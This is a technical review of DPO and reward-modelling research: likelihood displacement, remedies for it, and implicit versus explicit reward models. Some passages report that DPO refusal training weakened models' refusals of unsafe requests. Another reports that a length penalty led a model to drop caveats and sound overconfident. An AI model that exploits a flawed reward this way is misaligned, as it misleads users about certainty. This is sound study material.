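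The explanation is geometric. A language model computes a vector, the hidden state, from the text so far. A token's logit is the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Suppose these vectors had only one dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards "Yes". A unit step raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers those of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, but "Yes" gains the most. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes them as well, but subtracting two similar vectors can still cancel most of the meaning they share.

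Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred response should gain probability when each response is a single token. Their proof seems to conflict with these results, but it keeps the hidden state fixed and so leaves out this mechanism.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the two responses. The score is

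CHES = H_w·H_l − H_w·H_w

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for a fall in the preferred response's likelihood, but it uses hidden states instead of gradients. Computing it takes only one pass of the model over the data and no training.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues took groups of 512 pairs from five points in its range and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell in every model, while in the low-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. This suggests that shared wording is not the main cause of displacement in ordinary chat data, but it does not refute the shared-token explanation, since responses to open-ended prompts are rarely near-copies.

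### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement had its most serious effect when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Refusals were preferred to responses that complied, and a reward model chose between the two when both refused or both complied.

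After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Results on the test prompts were similar. The training had no other goal, such as making the models more helpful, that could explain the drop.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble the preference for "No" over "Never". Making the dispreferred refusal less likely also made the preferred one less likely, and compliant answers became more likely. Razin and colleagues found the same harm when they trained only on pairs of compliant responses.

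Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term for the preferred response also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less. To work, filtering had to remove at least 85% of this dataset. Human-labelled responses from a varied set of models caused no displacement and needed no filtering. On-policy data can improve chat quality, but a model that already behaves fairly consistently tends to produce pairs of very similar responses.

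### When a fall is harmless

DPO has improved many chat models while probably making the preferred responses less likely. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that such displacement is often benign in general instruction following. The lost probability may go to paraphrases of the preferred response or to better responses.

The RLHF objective can even require the preferred response's probability to fall. At the optimum, a response gains probability only if its exp(r/β) is higher than the average under the reference model, Z(x). Suppose half of what the reference model writes has the same reward as A and the other half has a reward 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, A's probability should fall to 24% of its original value, even though A was the best of the three responses that annotators saw. Asadi and colleagues similarly found in practice that the models with the highest preferred probabilities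 were not always the best.

Whether a fall in the preferred response's probability is a problem depends on where the data came from. If the response is a correct proof or was written by a much stronger model, there may be few better responses to gain the probability it loses. If it is only the less bad of two weak samples, the fall may be an improvement.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective while its output gets worse. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs (passes through the data) to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. They set β to 0.01, which lets the model move unusually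 far from the reference.

The preferred responses also kept losing probability. Of those that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% became less likely again in each of the next three. Displacement may not have caused the loss of quality, since both could result from moving too far from the reference model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 2.8B, win rate similarly peaked and then declined while ranking accuracy kept rising.

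Early stopping is the easiest precaution, but developers cannot tell from the training loss when to stop. They also need to track the log-probabilities of the preferred responses and evaluate sampled text during training.

### Penalties and supervised terms

DPOP, one of the first remedies, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

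L = −log σ( margin − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x)) )

In the original example list, A is above its reference log-probability, so the penalty is zero. After the drop of 10, A is 6 below it. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.6, so the adjusted margin of A over B is −0.3 instead of 0.3. This lower margin and the penalty's own gradient on A together raise the upward push on A's log-probability from 0.043 to 0.115, while the downward push on B rises only from 0.043 to 0.057.

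The extra push on A can also raise the dispreferred response. In the earlier case with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, doubling the weight on the preferred gradient raises the preferred log-probability by 2 × 4 − 5 = 3 units, instead of lowering it by 1. It also raises the dispreferred log-probability by 2 × 5 − 9 = 1, instead of lowering it by 4. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest weighting the gradients according to their lengths. A weight of 1.5 gives changes of +1 and −1.5, so the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. In their experiments on Reddit summaries, DPOP and three losses with a supervised term all raised the preferred log-probabilities, whereas DPO tended to lower them.

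*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026), by an independent researcher also named Yuan, examined what a supervised term does and doesn't preserve. The researcher trained Qwen3.5-4B with a DPO loss averaged over tokens, plus a supervised loss on the preferred response with a weight of 0.5. The 549 training pairs concerned company filings. Most contrasted a detailed answer with a shortened version that lacked figures and dates, and the rest contrasted a correct tool call with a call to the wrong tool.

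As intended, the term kept the preferred responses almost exactly as likely as under the reference model over eight runs. At least 96% of the margin came from the dispreferred responses, whose tokens became more than a million times less likely on average. That figure depends on the compressed, 4-bit version of the model used in training. When Yuan applied the same trained weights to the uncompressed model, the margin was less than half as large.

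Performance on other tasks was less stable:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability of correct answer, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a software call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Choosing one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The supervised term protected the preferred responses in the dataset, but not correct answers outside it. The problem was worst on the labelling task. Partway through training, about 20% of the model's outputs were invented labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. The model later invented fewer labels, but it chose the wrong one of the five valid labels more often.

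Yuan did not train a model without the supervised term, so the 30-point drop in accuracy could have come from that term, from the DPO loss, or from both. The results show only that accuracy can fall this much even when the preferred response's log-probability is stable.

### Constraints on probability mass

Asadi and colleagues add the missing second equation directly. Their method, which they later renamed C2-DPO, penalises any change in the combined log-probability of the two responses:

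penalty = λ · ( log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) + log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )²

In the original example, A rose by 4 and C fell by 5, so the sum is −1 and the penalty is λ. After the drop of 10, the changes are −6 and −15, so the sum is −21 and the penalty is 441λ. With λ = 0.0002, the value used in the main experiments, the upward push on A's log-probability rises from 0.029 to 0.037 and the downward push on C's falls from 0.029 to 0.021. If the sum were held at zero, any positive margin would put the preferred response above its reference probability and the other below its own.

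A second version keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant instead of the sum of their logarithms, so the preferred response can gain at most the probability that the dispreferred one started with. The logarithmic version did better in comparisons with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged. It also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO, DPOP and two other methods that aim to prevent displacement. On Reddit summaries, the constraint improved on the baseline only at higher sampling temperatures.

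### Other divergences

Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a divergence based on a function f of the ratio t = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). The usual derivation then gives a loss with β · f′(t) as the score, where f′ is the derivative of f. For KL, f(t) = t log t, which leads to the DPO loss.

The loss stays the same if the divergence is computed only over the responses in the dataset. It is therefore also consistent with an objective that does not penalise moving probability to unseen responses. Pipano and colleagues show that, if some unseen response has at least as high a reward, the optimum of that objective gives every response in the dataset a ratio of policy to reference probability no higher than the point where f is lowest. For KL, this point is 1/e, or 37% of the reference probability. They prove that f must have its minimum at 1 or above to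 avoid a fall in probability, but not that this condition is sufficient.

SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1 and gives a score of β · (log t)/t. The probability of preferred responses still fell in the experiments, but by much less than under DPO. The win rate against the untrained model was 50.8% after one epoch, 50.6% after two and 51.0% after four, so SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline in win rate but hardly improved the summaries.

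The shape of the score may explain both results. The score is highest when a response is e times as likely as under the reference model and falls beyond that, so the loss does not reward raising a preferred response further. The score also drops very quickly as a response becomes less likely. With β = 0.01, a response at e^−5 of its reference probability scores −7.4, compared with −0.05 under DPO. A modest fall in the dispreferred response's probability is then enough to make the loss small, and training nearly stops. Pipano and colleagues did not tune the settings for SquaredPO, so it may have room to improve.

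### Asymmetric constraints in vision-language models

*ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) weakens the push on the dispreferred response once the margin exceeds a target. Its loss is −log σ(s(y_w) − a · s(y_l)), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the gradient treats as a constant. The target is 0.1 times the total number of tokens in the two responses. For a pair with 200 tokens in total and scores of 10 and −20, the target is 20 and the margin is 30. Then a = (10 − 20) / (−20) = 0.5, which halves the push on the dispreferred response relative to the push on the preferred one. Below the target, a would be 1 and the loss would be ordinary DPO, although in practice *ACPO* keeps a between 0.3 and 0.95.

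In the ACPO experiments, InternVL3, an open model that answers questions about images, was trained on about 320,000 private preference pairs. On POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 88.5 before this training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO.

Huang and colleagues attribute the DPO model's lower score to likelihood displacement, but their measurements do not quite support this. Under DPO, the average score of preferred responses rose early in training, then fell back to about +2, while ACPO kept it near +10. A score of +2 is still above the reference model's level of zero, so there was no displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. ACPO may well reduce hallucination, but DPO must have increased it for some reason other than a net loss of probability for preferred responses.

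### Displacement in ranked lists

A longer list, like a pair, doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, but it can change how the gradients overlap. In the earlier example, the preferred response A has a squared gradient length of 4, and the gradient of its dispreferred near-copy B has an inner product of 5 with A's. At the start of training, DPO on this pair changes A's log-probability by 0.5 × (4 − 5) = −0.5 units. If we add a dispreferred response C whose gradient doesn't overlap with A's, the S-DPO loss pushes A up with weight 2/3 and pushes B and C down with weight 1/3 each, so A's log-probability changes by (2 × 4 − 5 − 0) / 3 = +1. If C is instead another near-copy with the same overlap as B, A's log-probability changes by (2 × 4 − 5 − 5) / 3 = −0.67.

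Lists should help when the dispreferred responses are varied, and make the problem worse when those responses are paraphrases of the best one. Eight samples from a model that nearly always refuses would be a poor list for refusal training, because nearly all of them would be refusals. Under the full Plackett–Luce loss, the last response gets the strongest downward push at the start of training, so overlap between the best and worst responses does the most harm.

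There is little direct evidence on whether listwise losses make preferred responses less likely. The main comparisons of these losses, including LiPO and Mult-DPO, rank methods by win rate or ranking quality, neither of which shows whether preferred responses lost probability. There are indirect signs that they can. Blume and colleagues had to add an ordinary next-token loss to keep their caption models able to write, and Song and colleagues' PRO includes a supervised term for a similar reason. NCA is the exception among the listwise losses. It sets a target for each score as well as for the gaps, and its developers reported that preferred responses kept their probability.

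Not all the pairwise remedies carry over to lists either. Asadi and colleagues' logarithmic constraint requires the two scores in a pair to sum to zero. If it applied to all three pairs in the example list, the scores of A, B and C would all have to be zero, which would rule out any ranking. A version for lists could instead require the scores of the whole list to sum to zero. Scores of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 already do, while the lowered scores of −0.6, −0.9 and −1.5 would incur a penalty.

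## Using a DPO-trained model to score new responses

A DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model, as the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, suggests. Its implicit reward can score any response, including one that was not in the training data. Suppose someone writes a fourth response, D, to the prompt in the example list, and the reference and trained models give it log-probabilities of −130 and −124. With β = 0.1, D scores 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, above A's 0.4, even though D is the least likely of the four responses under both models. Developers can use these scores to pick the best of several samples, to label new training pairs, or as the reward in reinforcement learning.

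The usual alternative is an explicit reward model, which often starts from the same language model. Developers replace the last layer, which gives every token a logit, with a single vector u. The reward is the inner product of u and the hidden state at the end of the response. Scoring a response this way takes one forward pass, while the implicit reward takes two, one through the DPO-trained model and one through the reference model.

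### Why the two kinds of reward should agree

Explicit and implicit reward models can be trained on the same pairs with the same loss, −log σ(reward difference). Since every reward function has an equivalent in the form DPO uses, the implicit reward can in principle express anything an explicit one can. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough language model, both recover the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

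Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, study the more realistic case of a model trained for a limited number of steps. They prove that the margin is positive on new examples with high probability, under conditions on how many different concepts the data covers and how similar the responses are in structure.

Their analysis also points to a weakness. For one-token responses and fixed hidden states, each training pair changes the margin of a new pair in proportion to

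σ(−margin of the training pair) · (overlap of the responses) · (similarity of the prompts)

The similarity is the inner product of the two prompts' hidden states. The overlap depends only on which tokens the pairs share. If the training pair prefers "Yes" to "No", the overlap is 2 when the new pair does too, but 0 when the new pair prefers "Sure" to "Nope". With zero overlap, the model learns nothing about the new pair from the training pair. This case matters most because a reward model has to score new responses.

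### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran the first systematic comparison. They trained both kinds of reward model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three datasets, with three random seeds. They then measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

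| Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Anthropic-HH | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

The explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward perform about equally well on familiar data, where the explicit model did better in 52% of individual comparisons. It did better in more than 90% of comparisons on unfamiliar data.

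Moving to another dataset changes the prompts, responses and annotators at once, so Lin and colleagues added two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same annotators had labelled. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 write new responses, which GPT-4 then labelled. The implicit reward did worse in both. Across all five settings (three training datasets and two controlled shifts), its accuracy was on average 3 percentage points lower and at most 7 points lower.

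This gap is consistent but modest compared with what both methods lose on new data. In the table, the explicit models fall by about 10 points when the dataset changes and the implicit ones by about 13. But after training on Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a point ahead of the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset.

### Scoring a correct answer without being able to write one

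One proposed explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task. Raising a response's score means making the response more likely, so the model seems to need to learn to write good answers. An explicit model only has to recognise them, which is much easier for many problems.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this reasoning is wrong. To see why, suppose we multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Every correct response now scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one, so reward accuracy is perfect. But the rescaling can only lower probabilities, so the model's chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference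 model found a correct answer once in 10^30 attempts, the new model would still need more than 10^25.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. Each prompt described a graph, and each response listed its points in some order. The researchers trained both implicit and explicit reward models from Pythia-1B. On new graphs, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. When prompted to write a route, the implicit model produced no valid ones, even for the training graphs.

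Razin and colleagues' result concerns only how accurately the implicit reward ranks responses, so the difficulty of writing good answers may still explain why DPO-trained models sometimes give worse answers than models trained with RLHF.

### Dependence on particular tokens

Razin and colleagues propose a different cause. The implicit reward depends heavily on the exact tokens in a response, while the explicit reward depends on the hidden state, which tends to reflect meaning.

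Suppose a model gives the next token probabilities of 50% for "Yes", 30% for "Sure", 15% for "No" and 5% for "Nope", and DPO trains it to prefer "Yes" to "No". Keep the hidden states fixed, so that only the tokens' own vectors change. A small step raises the logit of "Yes" by one unit and lowers the logit of "No" by one unit. The other two logits stay where they are. The probabilities must still sum to one, which subtracts 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35 units from every log-probability:

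| Token | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | +0.65 |
| Sure | 0 | −0.35 |
| No | −1 | −1.35 |
| Nope | 0 | −0.35 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its score falls by exactly as much as the score of "Nope", so the model has learned nothing about whether "Sure" or "Nope" is better.

Their theorem proves this in general when training responses are one token long and hidden states are fixed. DPO then changes only the vectors of tokens that occur in the training pairs. Two tokens that never occur there keep their logits on every prompt, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training lasts. The implicit reward's accuracy on such pairs is therefore 50%, counting a tie as half correct.

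Training an explicit reward model changes only the vector u. Each step moves u towards the hidden state of the preferred response and away from that of the dispreferred one. If the model already places "Sure" near "Yes" and "Nope" near "No", training it to prefer "Yes" to "No" also raises the reward of "Sure" and lowers that of "Nope", although neither was in the data. Over time, u comes to point in the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin. By the theorem, the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that this direction ranks correctly.

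With longer responses, training can lower the scores of paraphrases of the preferred response and raise those of paraphrases of the dispreferred one, which is worse than a tie. The effect of a training step on a new response is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in the training responses. Each term is the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, and tends to be negative when they differ but each would be likely in the other's place, as is often true of a response and its paraphrase. Razin's earlier work on likelihood displacement used essentially the same calculation.

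To test for this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy on the original wording, including on new prompts. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit models almost always preferred disagreement when the wording changed. The test is an extreme case, because a model can memorise eight responses and real preference data has far more varied wording.

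### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

The main experiments used real preference data and six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each one, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model on the same data with three random seeds. One set of models trained on UltraFeedback and the other on RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. To change the wording of UltraFeedback's test responses without changing their meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase them or translate them into French or Spanish. Average reward accuracy was:

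| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row supports their explanation best. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit models were nearly perfect on held-out problems from that dataset but close to chance on maths problems from elsewhere, where the explicit models' accuracy did not drop.

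Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes of the gap. The implicit reward uses the hidden states at every token, not just the last, and it subtracts the log-probability under a reference model. They trained explicit models on the hidden states of all the tokens, and implicit models without a reference model, but neither change explained the gap.

The first row is harder to reconcile with earlier results. Lin and colleagues found hardly any difference on familiar data, but here the explicit models lead by more than 10 points. Lin and colleagues' smallest model, Gemma-2B, scored 77.5% with an explicit reward after training on UltraFeedback and 74.8% with an implicit one. The two papers' explicit scores are close, and nearly all of the disagreement is in the implicit scores. The experiments used different base models, but this pattern suggests that the implicit reward may also be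 more sensitive to training settings, which Lin and colleagues had tuned for accuracy on UltraFeedback.

In the third row, the implicit reward is almost 10 points ahead. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this, and the advantage may not be general. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a public test for reward models. After training on Arena, the implicit reward led by 73.6% to 62.0%. After training on UltraFeedback, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, the explicit reward led by 83.0% to 71.7%. The implicit reward can do better on an unfamiliar subject, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

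If the reward is for reinforcement learning, the gaps between responses' scores matter as well as accuracy. Razin's earlier work found that small gaps make reinforcement learning slower. In every row of the table, the explicit models put larger gaps between responses than the implicit ones, relative to the overall spread of their scores.

### A 2026 benchmark of style preferences

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test whether a reward model can pick the response that suits a particular user, whereas most tests of reward models measure whether they pick the better response overall. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality and other aspects of style. They also wrote four prompts, each describing a situation that suits one of the responses. For example, a lawyer drafting a document needs a short, precise definition of armed robbery,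 while someone preparing a workshop for teenagers needs a chatty explanation. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

The benchmark, released in May 2026, covers 24 ways of scoring responses. This table includes one implicit reward model and two explicit ones. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the model gets right, and best-of-four accuracy is how often it puts the right response first:

| Reward model | Type | Pairwise | Best of four |
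|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Random guessing | – | 50% | 25% |

The Skywork model has the highest pairwise accuracy of all 24. It is 14.6 points ahead of the implicit model, but the two have different base models and training data, so this isn't a test of implicit against explicit rewards. The gap is 7.3 points between the two Tulu models, which share a base model but may not have trained on the same pairs.

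The other implicit model in the benchmark, Zephyr-7B, did about as badly, with a pairwise accuracy of 54.5%. But the two implicit models ranked the four responses identically across all three wordings of a prompt 56% to 59% of the time, about as often as the Skywork model (58%). A model that mostly ignores the style request and prefers the same kind of response every time would be expected to produce stable rankings with accuracy near chance.

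### What limited capacity does to the scores

The theory that predicts equal performance also assumes a model that can represent any reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* examines what happens when it can't. DPO then finds the closest reward the model can express, in the sense of minimising

sum over pairs of n · KL(true preference probability ‖ modelled preference probability)

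where n is the number of times the data compares that pair. If the model can express the true reward exactly, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair may worsen it on another, and the counts decide which pair wins.

The paper's three-response example, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, shows how this happens. If the reference model has θ = 0 and t = βθ, the scores are t, −t and 0, apart from a shared constant. No value of t fits all three pairs:

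| Pair | True reward gap | Gap in scores | t that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First over third | 1 | t | 1 |
| Second over first | 1 | −2t | −0.5 |
| Second over third | 2 | −t | −2 |

Only the comparison of the first response with the third favours a t above zero. The uneven counts that made DPO rank the best response last were 50 comparisons of that pair and five of each other pair. Those counts give a best compromise of t = 0.40, while equal counts give t = −0.43. More labels in the same proportions would not help, because these values already assume perfectly accurate preference frequencies.

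The reversal harms the model's output as well as its scores. With β = 1, the average true reward of its responses falls to 0.90, from 1.00 under the reference model. RLHF with the true reward could never do worse than the reference, since it can always leave the model unchanged. But in practice RLHF also relies on a learned reward, and an explicit reward model with limited capacity would involve the same kind of compromise.

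The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the score of each response in the training data. These numbers let the loss fit preferences that the model can't express, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing anything the model could have learned. The penalty relies on the fact that, when β is large, the optimal RLHF update depends on the rewards only through their average product with the gradient of log π_ref. In the example, that gradient is 1 for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for the third. The numbers 1.5, 1.5 and 0 have an average product of zero with this gradient, so they leave the RLHF solution unchanged. Adding them to the scores −0.5, 0.5 and 0 gives 1, 2 and 0. Every pair now fits perfectly, whatever the counts, and t = −0.5 is the RLHF solution for large β.

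Before training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO greatly improved the model's own answers, but this is not evidence that it made the model better at scoring responses. The numbers AuxDPO adds exist only for the training responses, so they cannot help score a new one. In the example, the scores without them are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which still put the first response below the third.

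### Splitting a list into pairs

The weighting by n matters whenever developers split ranked lists into pairs, because the method of splitting sets the counts. In the three-response example, the true order is second, first, third. Suppose developers send only some of the pairs to a large number of annotators:

| Pairs compared | Resulting t |
|---|---|
| All three equally | −0.43 |
| Best against each of the others | −0.79 |
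| Neighbours in the true order | −0.19 |
| Best against worst | −2.00 |
| Middle against worst | +1.00 |

The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, but the gap between the best and worst responses' scores ranges from 2 to −1. The best response scores highest under the first four choices, and only the last choice, which leaves that response out, reverses the order. Something similar could happen if a weak model generates the lists and rarely produces the best kind of answer. Most pairs would then compare mediocre responses with bad ones, and the fit would favour whatever distinguishes the two.

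The pair counts also determine how much each prompt influences the compromise. A list of eight responses contains 28 pairs and a list of two contains one, so if developers add up the pair losses, the first prompt has 28 times as much influence as the second. Averaging the loss within each list removes this imbalance. The lambda weights from the LiPO study multiply the loss of each pair, so their effect is similar to changing the counts.

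It is unclear how much this matters for large models, because a model with billions of parameters has far more freedom than one with a single parameter. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on all pairs and, separately, on only the pairs that include the best response, and the win rates differed by only one point. But they measured the quality of the model's writing rather than its scores, where the effect could be larger.

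### Length, and the bias that can replace it

The implicit reward sums log-probability ratios over tokens, so it is sensitive to length. If training has raised the log-probability of ordinary, helpful prose by 0.02 per token and β = 0.1, a 100-token response scores 0.2 and an equally good 500-token response scores 1.0. If training has instead lowered it by 0.02 per token, as likelihood displacement can, the scores are −0.2 and −1.0, and the shorter response scores higher. Length may account for some of the poor results on RMGAP, where Zhou and Li used this sum, unadjusted for length, as the implicit models' score. Responses there averaged 528 tokens in the most concise style and 1,117 in the most verbose.

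Dividing the score by length, as SimPO does with its own score, is an obvious correction. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, warn that correcting one bias can strengthen another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an explicit Skywork reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The responses became shorter but also more confident. The model's accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, but did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

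A plausible reason is that caveats add length. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, a 20-token caveat lowers the score by 1.6 points, so the model scores higher without it unless the reward model gives it more than 1.6 points.

An ordinary evaluation would not reveal such a shift. Developers usually check a corrected reward on a fixed set of responses, but training then moves the model towards responses the set may not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can always show whether a bias is gone or has moved, even if the true rewards are known. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included enough evidence to tell which had happened. They advise using the corrected reward to train a model, or to select the best of many samples, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results.

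The experiment used an explicit reward model, so it does not show how often this happens with implicit rewards. The same test is easy to run on a DPO-trained model. One can select the best of many samples by length-corrected score and check what else the selected responses have in common.

### Labelling further training data

The implicit reward works best on responses similar to its training data, where Lin and colleagues found it as accurate as an explicit model. One use that stays fairly close to that data is labelling the model's own output for another round of DPO. Lin and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B. They first trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, then had it write eight responses to each of a new set of prompts. A reward model scored the responses, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair. They did this for two rounds, using the model's own implicit reward in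 one version and an explicit reward model in the other. Length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval were:

| Source of labels | Before DPO | After DPO | After one more round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

Self-labelling added about 1 point over DPO alone, and using an explicit reward model added almost 4. Both results come from a single small model, and the 1-point gain could be noise.

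Even a small gain may seem surprising, because the model's own labels contain no new information about what people prefer. One possible explanation follows from the formula for the RLHF optimum. Suppose the trained model π_θ becomes the reference for the next round, and its implicit reward s becomes the reward. With the same β, the new optimum is proportional to

π_θ · exp(s/β) = π_ref · exp(2s/β)

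because exp(s/β) is the ratio π_θ/π_ref. This is the model that the same scores would have produced from the original reference with half the β. Self-labelling therefore pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved, and it can extend that change to new prompts.

In the example list, the log-probability of A relative to C was −20 under the reference model and −11 after training. Another round with the same scores would bring it to −2, and one more would bring it to +7, when the model would generate A more often than C. But the effect of any error in the scores would grow at the same rate. If the model had wrongly learned to score C above A, each round would make C more likely relative to A.

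Training an explicit reward model takes extra computation, but not much at this scale. Lin and colleagues report that training one with 2 billion parameters on about 100,000 examples took around 12 hours on an A100 graphics processor. For a developer who already generates eight responses per prompt and trains on the results, the larger gain is worth the extra computation.
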